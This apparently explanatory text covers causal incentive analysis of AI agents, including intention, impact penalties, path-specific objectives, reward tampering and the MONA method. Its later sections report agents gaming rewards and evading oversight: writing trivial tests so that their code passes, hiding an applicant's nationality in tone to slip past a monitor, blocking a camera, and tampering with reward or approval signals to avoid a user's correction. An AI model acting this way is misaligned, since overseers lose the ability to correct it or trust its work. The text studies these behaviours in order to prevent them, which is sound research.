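An agent may influence a variable even if it has no incentive to do so. Carey and colleagues warn that one variable may act as a proxy for another. For example, a recommender might be rewarded only for how agitated a user's friends become when they see the same posts as the user. The user's own agitation is not on any path to utility, so the recommender has no instrumental control incentive on it. But posts that agitate the friends will probably agitate the user too, so the recommender will choose much the same posts as it would if it had that incentive.

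### Several decisions

When an agent makes several decisions, its incentives at one can depend on its policy at the others. In Carey's combination lock example from earlier, the combination is 9-9 and the lock stores both digits entered. The second stored digit has an instrumental control incentive if the agent enters 9 as the first digit, but not if it enters 8.

Carey therefore distinguishes four versions of the incentive. It may be present under every policy for the other decisions, under every optimal policy, under at least one optimal policy, or under at least one policy of any kind. The table applies these versions to the second stored digit. The lock in the second row is Carey's, and the other three are invented variations:

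| What the agent earns | Every policy | Every optimal policy | Some optimal policy | Some policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the second digit is 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 if both digits are 9 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 if both digits are 9 or the first is 0 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1 if both digits are 9, but 2 if the first is 0 | No | No | No | Yes |

With the third lock, an agent can succeed by entering 9-9, where the second digit matters, or 0 followed by any digit. With the fourth, every optimal policy starts with 0, so the second digit matters only to an agent that has already made a mistake. The versions about optimal policies suit a fully trained system, while the other two also cover a system that still makes mistakes.

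Each version implies the ones to its right in the table, so ruling out the weakest, which only has to hold for some policy, rules out all four. The single-decision test can do this, as it can for response incentives, if we treat the other decisions as ordinary variables. An ordinary variable can have any function, including any policy the agent might follow at the decision it replaces. If no path runs from the decision we are analysing through X to a utility node, no policy at the other decisions can create an incentive on X.

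*MONA* (2025) applies the test this way to each action in a multi-step task. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to maximise reward over the whole task. Each action can influence all later states and rewards, so the agent has a control incentive on all of them. The paper's training method limits this incentive to the state and rewards that immediately follow each action.

Another option is to treat the agent's whole policy as a single decision. Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out that this works only when there is one agent, and that it no longer shows which decision an incentive belongs to. But analysing one decision at a time assumes that the policies at the other decisions stay fixed, which can be unrealistic. Value of control and the instrumental control incentive both involve a hypothetical change to the agent's environment, and other agents may adapt to such a change.

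The single-decision test can mislead when applied to an actor-critic system, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic scores them. The actor is trained to get high scores, and the critic is trained to give scores that match the reward that follows. The actor's utility is its score, which depends on the action and the critic's policy but not on the state that the action leads to. There is no path from the action through the state to the score, so the test rules out an instrumental control incentive on the state. But a well-trained critic gives high scores to actions that lead to rewarding states, and the actor learns to choose those actions, so it behaves as if it were trying to control the state. Everitt, Fox and colleagues suggest using the test only when nothing else in the system adapts to the change in question.

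## When is an agent's influence intended, and when is it a side effect?

As we saw earlier, an agent can have an instrumental control incentive on a variable even when its influence leaves it worse off. Suppose that agitation makes users less likely to click on either kind of post:

| Posts | Chance of a click if calm | Chance of a click if agitated |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Provocative | 0.9 | 0.7 |

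The posts affect users' moods as before. Provocative posts get 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.76 clicks per user and neutral posts get 0.26, so provocative posts are still better. But if provocative posts affected moods the way neutral posts do, they would get 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86. The recommender therefore has the incentive on mood, although agitating users reduces its clicks by 0.10 per user. If it could set moods directly, it would make every user calm and get 0.90.

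*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) allows for this by describing the incentive in terms of whether an optimal agent would "benefit (or suffer)" from its influence. We need a definition of intention to determine whether the recommender agitates users on purpose.

### Would the agent have done it anyway?

People do not intend everything they expect to cause. Logicians call this the problem of side effects, and *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) argues that existing logics of intention still count too many consequences as intended. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He knows the car will burn, but that is not why he starts the fire.

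Ward and colleagues use much the same test for such cases as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) do in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. We compare the policy the agent chose with one it rejected, supposing that the rejected policy would have had the same effect on X. If the rejected policy would then have been at least as good, the agent intended to influence X. Bob would not have set fire to his garage if the insurer were going to pay him anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still have started the fire if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy it.

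In symbols, let π be the chosen policy, π′ the rejected one and X_π the value of X under π. The condition is

E_π′[U(X_π)] ≥ E_π[U].

An agent may have several reasons for an action, each of which would be enough by itself. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine that Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella will have lunch. He values each death at 50 units and risks going to jail. If one of them were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill the other. He would stay at home only if both were going to die anyway. The definition therefore uses a smallest set of variables for which the agent would act differently if those outcomes were going to happen anyway, and counts the agent as intending to influence every variable in the set. If Louis cared only about killing Rufus, the set would contain only Rufus's death, and Sibella's would be a side effect.

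### Would the agent still have done it without the effect?

Carey calls this "additive" intent, because it adds the effect on X to the rejected policy. He also proposes a "subtractive" version, which takes the effect away from the chosen policy and asks whether that policy would then be no better than the rejected one:

E_π[U(X_π′)] ≤ E_π′[U].

In both versions, the chosen policy must have been better to begin with, and X must belong to a smallest set that passes.

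The original recommender chose provocative posts (0.62 clicks per user) over neutral ones (0.34). If neutral posts agitated users as much as provocative ones do, they would get 0.44 clicks per user. That is still below 0.62, so the recommender has no additive intent to influence mood. If provocative posts agitated users only as much as neutral ones do, they would get 0.32, which is no better than the 0.34 for neutral posts, so the recommender does have subtractive intent.

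The two versions disagree because the posts and the user's mood interact. Provocative posts have an advantage of 0.28 over neutral ones. Adding the extra agitation to neutral posts gains only 0.10 (the natural indirect effect), but removing it from provocative posts loses 0.30 (the reverse indirect effect). In a linear model these effects are the same size, so the two versions give the same answer for a single variable.

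In the model where agitation makes users less likely to click, neither test is met. Neutral posts with the extra agitation would earn 0.16, well below 0.76, and provocative posts without it would earn 0.86, well above 0.26. The recommender therefore has an instrumental control incentive on mood but no intention of either kind to influence it.

Neither test measures how much an agent relies on an effect. Suppose calm users in the original model clicked on neutral posts at a rate of 0.27 instead of 0.3. Neutral posts would then yield 0.316, which is less than 0.32, so the recommender would no longer have subtractive intent. But it would still lose 0.30 clicks per user without the extra agitation.

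The absence of additive intent in the original model also depends on mood being the only variable between the posts and the click. Suppose we add a variable for the headline, which carries all of the posts' effect on clicks that doesn't go through mood. If neutral posts came with both a provocative headline and the extra agitation, they would earn 0.62, and neither change would be enough by itself. Mood and headline would then be joint reasons, like the two deaths in Louis's plan, and the recommender would have additive intent to influence both.

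Looking for sets of variables also helps when an agent has a backup. The shop described earlier makes a sale if either its email or its text message arrives, so it loses the sale only if we remove both messages. The shop therefore has subtractive intent to influence both. It also has additive intent, since a customer who was going to get the email anyway would buy without the shop doing anything.

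### Compared with which alternative?

Intention depends on which rejected policies we consider. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a man chooses between two jobs that pay the same. One would impress his girlfriend, which is worth 3 units to him, and the other would please his parents, which is worth 2. The pay is worth 5, and working subtracts 1. He takes the job that impresses his girlfriend, for a total of 7.

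If the alternative is not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. Either benefit alone would be worth less than 7, but both together, without the cost of working, would be worth 8. If the alternative is the other job, he intends only to impress her, because he would be paid either way. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest comparing an action with a default, such as doing nothing, and sometimes with what society regards as the moral choice. They accept that people may disagree about which alternatives are appropriate.

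### Which outcome did the agent intend?

A surgeon who operates on a dying patient intends to influence whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend that outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner draw this distinction with a second definition, in which the agent intends the outcome it would most like among those it thinks possible.

Ward and colleagues object that the best outcome may be one the agent cannot influence. They describe a recommender whose users sometimes fall asleep with the app running, which adds a lot of viewing time. On the second definition, the recommender intends people to watch only when they are asleep, although it did nothing to make them fall asleep. Ward and colleagues instead ask, for each possible setting of the noise, whether guaranteeing the outcome in that setting is part of what would make the rejected policy as good as the chosen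 one. They prove that, under this definition, an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision actually caused that outcome according to its own model. For example, a recommender that set out to agitate its users would not intentionally agitate the irritable ones, who become agitated whatever they read.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses this definition to distinguish deception from accidentally misleading someone. It applies the definition to an algorithm's design, so an outcome is intended if causing it is the reason the algorithm is built the way it is.

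### Beliefs and the actual environment

Intention depends on what the agent believes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss an old example in which a man plans to kill his uncle. On the way to the uncle's house, he is so nervous that he loses control of his car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because he didn't know the pedestrian was his uncle.

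We should test for intention using a model of the agent's beliefs, and for an instrumental control incentive using a model of the actual environment, so the two tests can give different results. Suppose the recommender has learned that provocative posts earn 0.62 clicks per user and neutral posts 0.34, but its model leaves out any effect of mood on clicking. In that model, changing users' moods would not change either figure, so the recommender has no intention of either kind to influence mood. It still has an instrumental control incentive of 0.30 on mood in the actual environment.

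This makes it hard to attribute intentions to systems that learn by trial and error. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers a legal definition by the philosopher Antony Duff, on which someone intends a result if they want it, believe their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. A system's reward could count as what it wants. But a system that has only learned which actions tend to be rewarded has no model of their consequences, and the paper concedes that calling what it has learned a belief may stretch the word too far. Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural version of their definition, which avoids the need to inspect beliefs. It tests whether the agent changes its policy when someone guarantees the outcome, and they try it on language models.

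There is still no agreed formal definition of intention. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) reports that a standard textbook on multi-agent systems calls the search for one "the road to hell".

Both kinds of intent have the same graphical test as the instrumental control incentive. Without a path of arrows from the decision through X to a utility node, adding or removing the effect on X does not change the agent's utility, so neither kind of intent is present. A diagram can therefore rule out intention, but it cannot distinguish a recommender that gains clicks by agitating its users from one that loses clicks by doing so, because both have the same arrows.

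### Impact incentives

Users may care about being agitated whether or not the recommender intended it. Carey therefore defines an impact incentive, which covers side effects as well as means. The definition requires a baseline policy, a distance measure between values of a variable X, and a threshold. There is an impact incentive on X if every optimal policy moves X further than the threshold from its value under the baseline policy, in at least one setting of the noise.

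For the recommender, suppose the baseline is neutral posts, and the distance is 1 if a user's mood differs from what it would have been under the baseline and 0 otherwise. Provocative posts change the mood of the excitable half of users, so there is an impact incentive for any threshold below 1. This is true even if mood has no effect on clicking.

The table compares four versions of the recommender. In all of them, provocative posts are the best choice and agitate the same users:

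| Effect of agitation on clicks | Instrumental control incentive | Additive intent | Subtractive intent | Impact incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts matter only through mood (calm users click at 0.2, agitated users at 0.8) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Original model | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agitation reduces clicks | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Mood has no effect (neutral posts earn 0.34, provocative posts 0.62) | No | No | No | Yes |

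An impact incentive is possible if and only if X and some utility node are both descendants of the decision. X does not have to affect the utility. If X is not a descendant, it has the same value under every policy. If no utility node is a descendant, every policy is optimal, so the agent has no need to depart from the baseline. If both are descendants, we can construct a model in which X and the utility each copy the decision. The optimal choice is then 1, which gives X a different value than it has under a baseline policy that always chooses 0.

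Impact incentives depend on the choice of baseline as much as intention does. If we chose provocative posts as the baseline, the recommender would have no impact incentive on mood in any of the four versions, because its optimal policy would be the same as the baseline.

### Penalising impact

An obvious way to limit side effects is to subtract a penalty from the agent's utility for moving X away from its baseline value. The new objective is

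U − λ × (distance of X from its baseline value),

where λ sets the size of the penalty. On the diagram, this adds a utility node for the penalty, with an arrow from X. There is now a path from the decision through X to a utility node, even if there was none before. The penalty therefore gives the agent a reason to control the variable it is supposed to leave alone.

In the last version in the table, mood has no effect on clicks, and the recommender has no instrumental control incentive on it. Suppose we add a penalty of λ for each user whose mood differs from what neutral posts would have produced. Provocative posts change half of users' moods, so their value becomes 0.62 − 0.5λ. If λ is 0.4, provocative posts are still the best choice, with a value of 0.42, but their value would be 0.62 if they left moods unchanged. If λ is 1, neutral posts are best, with a value of 0.34, but their value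 would fall to −0.16 if users had the moods that provocative posts produce. In both cases, the penalty gives the recommender an instrumental control incentive on mood.

How the agent acts on this incentive depends on the baseline. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warned that an agent penalised for any change to its environment would also resist changes unrelated to its own actions. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this in a small simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent only has to walk to a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it touches the sushi. When penalised for departures from the starting state, the agent took the sushi off the belt so that the customer could not eat it.

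Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, define this "interference incentive" formally. They remove the task reward, leaving only the term meant to prevent side effects. An interference incentive exists if some policy then scores better than the baseline policy. For example, suppose all users start out calm and the recommender is penalised for each one who becomes agitated. Neutral posts agitate a fifth of them. If the recommender could also show soothing posts that agitated nobody, it would have a reason to manage users' moods even with no reward for clicks. This reason disappears if the penalty instead compares each user with how neutral posts would have left them, because neutral posts then incur no penalty.

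Measuring impact against what would have happened if the agent had done nothing prevents interference but causes another problem. In a second environment from 2018, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as an impact. To undo this impact, the agent puts the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward.

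One solution is to compare each action only with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is then penalised once for moving the vase and gains nothing by putting it back. But sometimes we want an agent to undo its effects. The 2020 paper describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. Unless the agent closes the door, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The penalty for opening the door already includes this predicted damage. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so the agent has no reason to prevent it.

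Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, conclude that no existing baseline allows useful undoing while preventing harmful undoing. Rewarding the agent for as long as its task stays complete would discourage it from putting the vase back on the belt, but would also give it a reason to avoid being switched off. Doing nothing may also be unsafe, for instance when the agent is driving on a motorway. Where small actions have large and unpredictable consequences, almost anything the agent does incurs a heavy penalty, so it may do nothing unless the designers make the penalty too weak to prevent harm.

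If distance is measured only by whether the agent can still reach the starting state, the penalty is the same whether it breaks one vase or a hundred. The penalty in the 2018 paper instead grows with the number of states the agent can no longer reach, so breaking more vases brings a larger penalty. Lindner and colleagues point out that such measures still penalise good and bad effects alike.

Both problems arise in real recommenders. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) uses random recommendations as its baseline and treats the preference changes they produce as "natural". It acknowledges that this will penalise some harmless policies. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) objects that some users welcome changes in their tastes. The size of a preference change doesn't show whether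 the user is glad of it, so the paper argues that the system must also learn which changes people want.

Sometimes designers want the agent to control the variable. Carey's example is a recommender whose users are drifting towards political extremism because of what other people post. Removing the recommender's reasons to influence users' opinions would not stop the drift. A penalty for departing from a suitable baseline would give the recommender a reason to suppress the extremist content.

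## Can an agent be trained to ignore one path of influence?

Penalising the recommender for changing users' moods gives it an incentive to manage those moods. A path-specific objective avoids this by training the recommender only on the effects of its actions that do not pass through a protected variable, in this case mood. The recommender can still observe users' moods and will still affect them, but clicks it gains by changing a mood no longer count towards its score.

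### Which variables need protection

Farquhar and colleagues designed these objectives for what they call "delicate" variables, which are both subtle and manipulable. A variable is subtle if it is hard to write a suitable reward for it, and manipulable if an agent that deliberately influences it can easily do harm. Political beliefs are an example, because few people would want a company to decide which beliefs its users should hold, and an agent with a reason to change those beliefs might do a lot of damage.

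A variable can be subtle for several reasons. There may be no ethical ranking of its values, or designers may not trust themselves to write one down. A reward may be illegal, as when rewarding a trading system for moving an asset's price would amount to market manipulation. If the variable is the program that calculates the reward, the agent may be able to rewrite the program and escape any punishment for doing so. Some roles also deliberately exclude certain concerns. For example, judges have to apply the law whatever the political consequences.

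Leaving a delicate variable out of the reward doesn't solve the problem. The original recommender gets a reward only for clicks, but it still has an instrumental control incentive on mood.

### Scoring an action with a default mood

To build a path-specific objective, designers first choose a default action. They then score each possible action by the utility it would bring if the protected variable had the value it would have had under the default action. For the recommender, with neutral posts as the default, the score of posts d is

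E[U(d, O₀)].

The scores are the two terms of the natural direct effect calculated earlier, 0.34 for neutral posts and 0.32 for provocative ones. An agent trained on them therefore switches to neutral posts, and the site gets 0.28 fewer clicks per user.

This objective removes the instrumental control incentive because the agent is now optimal for an edited diagram with no arrow from the posts to mood. The graphical test rules out the incentive in that diagram.

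When an agent acts repeatedly, the designers also have to cut the indirect routes. If long visits agitated users, for example, the recommender could still influence mood by prolonging visits. From the current step onwards, Farquhar and colleagues therefore cut the arrows into the protected variable from both the agent's actions and the rest of the environment. The default value must not depend, even indirectly, on the action it helps to score.

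### Where the default comes from

There are three main ways to choose the default value:

- *A baseline policy.* Designers pick a policy they trust and simulate how the protected variable would develop under it. This is the most principled option, but it requires a good simulation.
- *A rule for the state.* Designers write down how the variable tends to change by itself, without specifying a policy.
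- *A frozen state.* Designers record the variable's current value and keep using it, which works if they expect little change.

The choice can reverse the agent's behaviour. In the recommender, provocative posts score higher than neutral ones whenever the default leaves more than a quarter of users agitated:

| Default | Share agitated | Score of neutral posts | Score of provocative posts |
|---|---|---|---|
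| Frozen state, with every user calm | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Baseline policy of neutral posts | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Rule that 30% of users become agitated | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Baseline policy of random posts | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.47 |

None of these four objectives gives the agent an instrumental control incentive on mood. But under the last two, the agent shows everyone provocative posts, because it treats a fairly agitated population as given and chooses the posts that such a population clicks on. Even a baseline of random recommendations, which may seem neutral, leads here to the same behaviour as ordinary training. It may also be difficult for designers to find out what would have happened under a default.

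### Other methods with the same structure

Several earlier proposals are special cases of path-specific objectives. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues suggested learning a model of users' preferences, freezing it, and rewarding a recommender for the clicks that the frozen model predicts. This is a special case with a frozen state. Changing what real users like does not increase the agent's reward, because the model does not change with them.

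*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies similar ideas to agents that can alter their own reward function. Its example is a small grid world where the agent pushes objects into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially favours rocks by mistake. The user corrects the mistake if the agent walks past. The agent can also change the rewards itself by stepping on certain tiles. An ordinary agent sets the rewards for both rocks and diamonds to +1 and collects everything.

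One remedy is current-reward-function optimisation, in which the agent evaluates future states with its current reward function. This fixes the function used for evaluation, but another path may remain, because a changed reward function would alter the agent's later actions and therefore how many rocks it collects. An agent that takes this into account avoids the user, keeps its faulty reward function and gathers rocks. The designers can remove the remaining path by having the agent plan as if its current reward function would also govern its later actions. Such an agent has no reason to avoid the user or touch the tiles, so it receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

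Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, used the idea of judging changes by current values to filter what an agent learns from. When a new experience brings an unexpected reward, the system simulates further training with and without that experience. It then scores both policies by its current estimates of value, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. In a version of the diamond task, a switch raises the observed reward for rocks to 10, and the filter rejected the experiences that would have taught the agent to exploit the switch. Across four grid worlds and three simulated robot-control tasks, agents with the filter performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward.

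The filter needs initial data without exploits and extra computation for each check. It also depends on an accurate model of the world. In one task, a bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato to the agent, and the filter worked only when its model tracked the real tomatoes.

Another proposal for preventing reward tampering is to have the agent optimise the reward function that the user would have given it if it had followed a safe baseline policy, such as going to the user and staying there. In the grid world, that reward function favours diamonds. However, the agent may ignore a correction that the user actually makes if the user would not have made it under the safe policy. The agent may also have an incentive to learn more about what the user wants, which could become a problem if, for example, it forcefully interrogated the user.

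### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) considers agents that learn from a supervisor's approval of their actions but can tamper with the approval signal. Normally, an agent receives feedback on the action it has just taken. If that action inflated the feedback, training makes the agent more likely to repeat it. With decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one and receives feedback on the other.

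Suppose that tampering adds an amount c to any feedback the agent receives. Let k be the action the supervisor rates, and δ(k) the supervisor's true approval of it. Let g(k) be the change to the policy's parameters that makes k more likely. The average update is then

E[(δ(k) + c) × g(k)] = E[δ(k) × g(k)] + E[c] × E[g(k)].

We can separate the second term into two averages because c depends on the action carried out, which the agent drew independently of k. The average of g(k) is always zero, since a policy's actions cannot all become more likely at once. The second term is therefore zero, so on average the agent learns from the true approval.

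Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The distance between two blocks encodes the feedback, so an agent can tamper with it by moving a block. The table gives the results for agents trained with standard reinforcement learning, with two forms of approval, and with a reward signal they could not alter:

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
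|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing long-term reward with approval of single actions. Agents trained on ordinary approval tampered when they happened to pass a block, but didn't seek out opportunities to do so. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. Both approval methods used an artificial supervisor that already knew which actions were good in the long run.

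Farquhar and colleagues interpret decoupled approval as using the agent's own policy as the baseline and drawing the default action from it separately. This works if tampering adds the same amount to the feedback on every action, because the ranking of the actions then stays the same whatever the default. The recommender does not meet the analogous condition, because agitation raises the click rate more for provocative posts than for neutral ones.

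Suppose we nevertheless scored the recommender's posts using the moods that a separate draw from its own policy would produce. If it currently showed provocative posts to more than 10% of users, over a quarter of users would be agitated by default, so provocative posts would score higher and training would make them more common. Below 10%, training would make them rarer, so the recommender's final behaviour would depend on where it started. Standard proofs that training converges apply only if the default does not depend on the agent's current policy.

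### The barging task

The first of two experiments in the 2022 paper shows what an agent with a path-specific objective does when the protected variable changes anyway. The agent's task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. Taking the long route earns a reward of 1 and taking the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route. The agent can push that person into a river to clear the short route.

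The person's position is the protected variable, and the default freezes it at "on the path". Under this objective the short way appears to stay blocked after barging, so the agent takes the long way. To judge the results, Farquhar and colleagues also calculated a corrected return with a penalty of 11 for barging, which the agents never saw during training:

| Agent | Return | Corrected return |
|---|---|---|
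| Standard | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The agent in the last row sometimes barges by accident. It then takes the short way, because the person is already in the river and the default for its next action starts from there. The objective removes only the gain from changing the person's position, so the agent can still take that position into account when it acts.

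A penalty for barging would also have worked in this simple task. The path-specific objective is for cases where nobody can write a suitable penalty.

### The recommender simulation

The second experiment used a simulation developed by David Krueger and colleagues, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Small neural networks recommend articles and learn from clicks. Users who click become more loyal and visit more often, and all users become more interested in whatever they see. The training process periodically copies the most successful networks over the least successful ones. This selection favours networks that make users' tastes more predictable, even though each network's own objective is only to predict the next click.

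Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate, but not their loyalty, since earning loyalty through good service seems acceptable. They changed the score used to choose which networks to copy, replacing users' actual preferences with default ones. They tried all three kinds of default: users' initial preferences, the preferences that random recommendations would produce, and preferences set by a rule that makes each user's favourite topic slightly more appealing at every step.

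Over 100 runs with different random seeds, all three defaults slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, though the random baseline policy slowed it slightly more than the other two. The networks predicted clicks about as accurately as before, users' loyalty changed at about the same rate, and training took less than 15% longer. Krueger and colleagues had instead proposed moving the networks between separate groups of users. This reduced the drift at first because it slowed learning, but it later made the networks more accurate and increased the drift.

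Preferences still drifted under the path-specific objectives. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because users in this simulation come to like whatever they see. An accurate recommender causes more drift as a side effect of predicting preferences well, since it repeatedly shows each user the same topics.

### When side effects are harmless

A path-specific objective makes an agent safe only if the protected variable is stable, meaning that an agent with no motive to influence it is unlikely to harm it. A puzzle box is manipulable because someone can take it apart by pressing the right spots, but it is stable because it would survive being used as a mallet.

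A small change to the recommender shows what can happen without stability. Suppose that calm users click on provocative posts at a rate of 0.4 instead of 0.2. With moods as they would be under neutral posts, provocative posts now score

0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.48,

against 0.34 for neutral posts. The path-specific agent therefore shows everyone provocative posts, and 70% of users become agitated instead of 20%. An ordinary agent would do the same, because the actual click rate for provocative posts is now 0.68. Removing the instrumental control incentive has made no difference to users. An impact incentive on mood remains.

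It is hard to prove that a variable is stable, though a single counterexample can show that it isn't. Political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people constantly meet influences that pull in different directions. But if the articles a user finds most interesting also happen to radicalise that user, a recommender would still recommend them, even with no incentive to change anyone's politics.

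*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* raises the same concern about methods that only stop a system from planning to manipulate people. In its simulation, even a recommender that looked only one step ahead pushed users towards one region of preferences, though less strongly than one trained to maximise long-term engagement. The paper instead proposes predicting how a recommender will change people before deploying it. The researchers trained a model on records of what simulated users had seen and chosen, then used it to estimate how users' preferences would develop under other recommenders.

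They also trained a recommender on the sum of three scores for the items users chose. The first score used each user's current preferences, the second their initial preferences, and the third their "natural" preferences under random recommendations. The second and third resemble path-specific objectives with a frozen state and a baseline policy, respectively, although users still chose items with their altered preferences. The first score keeps the usual incentive, which the other two only counterbalance.

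| Recommender | Engagement by current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-term recommender got the most engagement, but from items users would not have liked with their original tastes. Adding the other two scores reduced engagement by about 30% and kept users much closer to both sets of reference preferences. These figures come from a simulation designed to reward changing people's preferences. Carey warns more generally that redesigning a system to remove an incentive may make it perform worse.

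### Cutting the paths to later rewards

Another way to cut a path is to remove the rewards at its end. *MONA* does this in tasks with several steps, to stop an agent from learning to use one step to set up an exploit at a later one. Each action earns only its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later. The agent can still learn to act with the future in mind, but it relies on the overseer's foresight to do so.

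The researchers tested this on two tasks with the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the first, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but very simple tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. With the new method, it earned less reward in training but did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

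In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten version. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning avoided the penalty by encoding the nationality in its tone, for instance by describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Changing only the stated nationality sharply reduced this model's performance. The model trained by the new method was unaffected by the change and scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

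The third task was a grid world in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera and push in a second box for extra reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures for neural-network agents from the original project's released data. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent exploited the camera 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. With the new method, these figures were 0% and 99.9%.

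The method does not prevent exploits that take only one step. In the programming task, for example, the model could still write code that hard-codes the answers its tests expect. The method also leaves the agent with an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action.

The overseer's approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action. In one version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model. The frozen copy responded to the tone of the rewritten application, so the model being trained again learned to hide nationality in the tone. Basing approval on outcomes had restored the path of influence that the method was meant to remove.

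However, if approval depends only on whether a plan looks good to the overseer, the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. In the paper's example, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but proved to be brilliant. An agent trained on those players' approval would probably never have learned it. In 2025, the researchers therefore advised developers to improve monitoring before resorting to this method. They intended it mainly for future systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate.

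In practice, an overseer's approval would often have to come from a trained model. Heath tested a trained approval model in the camera task. The best version never exploited the camera, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so it had probably not learned the task. An agent that rarely gets a box into the hole is also unlikely to discover that blocking the camera helps, so the absence of exploits is only weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

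## Can experiments measure these incentives?

The incentive definitions compare what happens in a single case under two incompatible choices, but an experiment can show the result of only one. Carey notes that response incentives, instrumental control incentives and impact incentives all involve such cross-world quantities, so an experiment may fail to determine them however many users it includes.

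Experiments can answer some cross-world questions. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2012) works out which ones, given that no experiment can reproduce both the evidence that something happened and an action that contradicts it. For example, when a coin flip chooses the recommender's posts, the users who saw provocative posts are a random sample, so we know that 34% of them would have clicked on neutral posts. But if we ask only about users who became agitated and clicked, the answer could be 45% or 34%, depending on how we model the noise.

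### Two models of a sprinkler

Carey illustrates the difficulty with two models of a sprinkler that is on half the time. With slightly adjusted numbers, they contain these kinds of grass:

| Kind of grass | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy whether or not the sprinkler is on | 0% | 10% |
| Healthy only if the sprinkler is on | 90% | 80% |
| Healthy only if the sprinkler is off | 10% | 0% |
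| Never healthy | 0% | 10% |

In both models, 90% of the grass is healthy if we turn the sprinkler on and 10% if we turn it off. Transplanting healthy grass doesn't affect the sprinkler in either model. The models therefore predict the same result for every experiment.

Suppose we find some healthy grass and ask how likely it is that it would be healthy with the sprinkler set on. In the first model, the grass could be healthy because it needs water and the sprinkler is on (probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45), or because it needs to stay dry and the sprinkler is off (0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05). Only the first kind would be healthy with the sprinkler on, so the probability is 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. In the second model, any grass that can be healthy is healthy with the sprinkler on, so the probability is 1.

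The models also differ on harm, since the sprinkler ruins a tenth of the grass in the first model and none in the second. If we assume watering never harms grass, only the second model fits the experiments, but no experiment can confirm the assumption.

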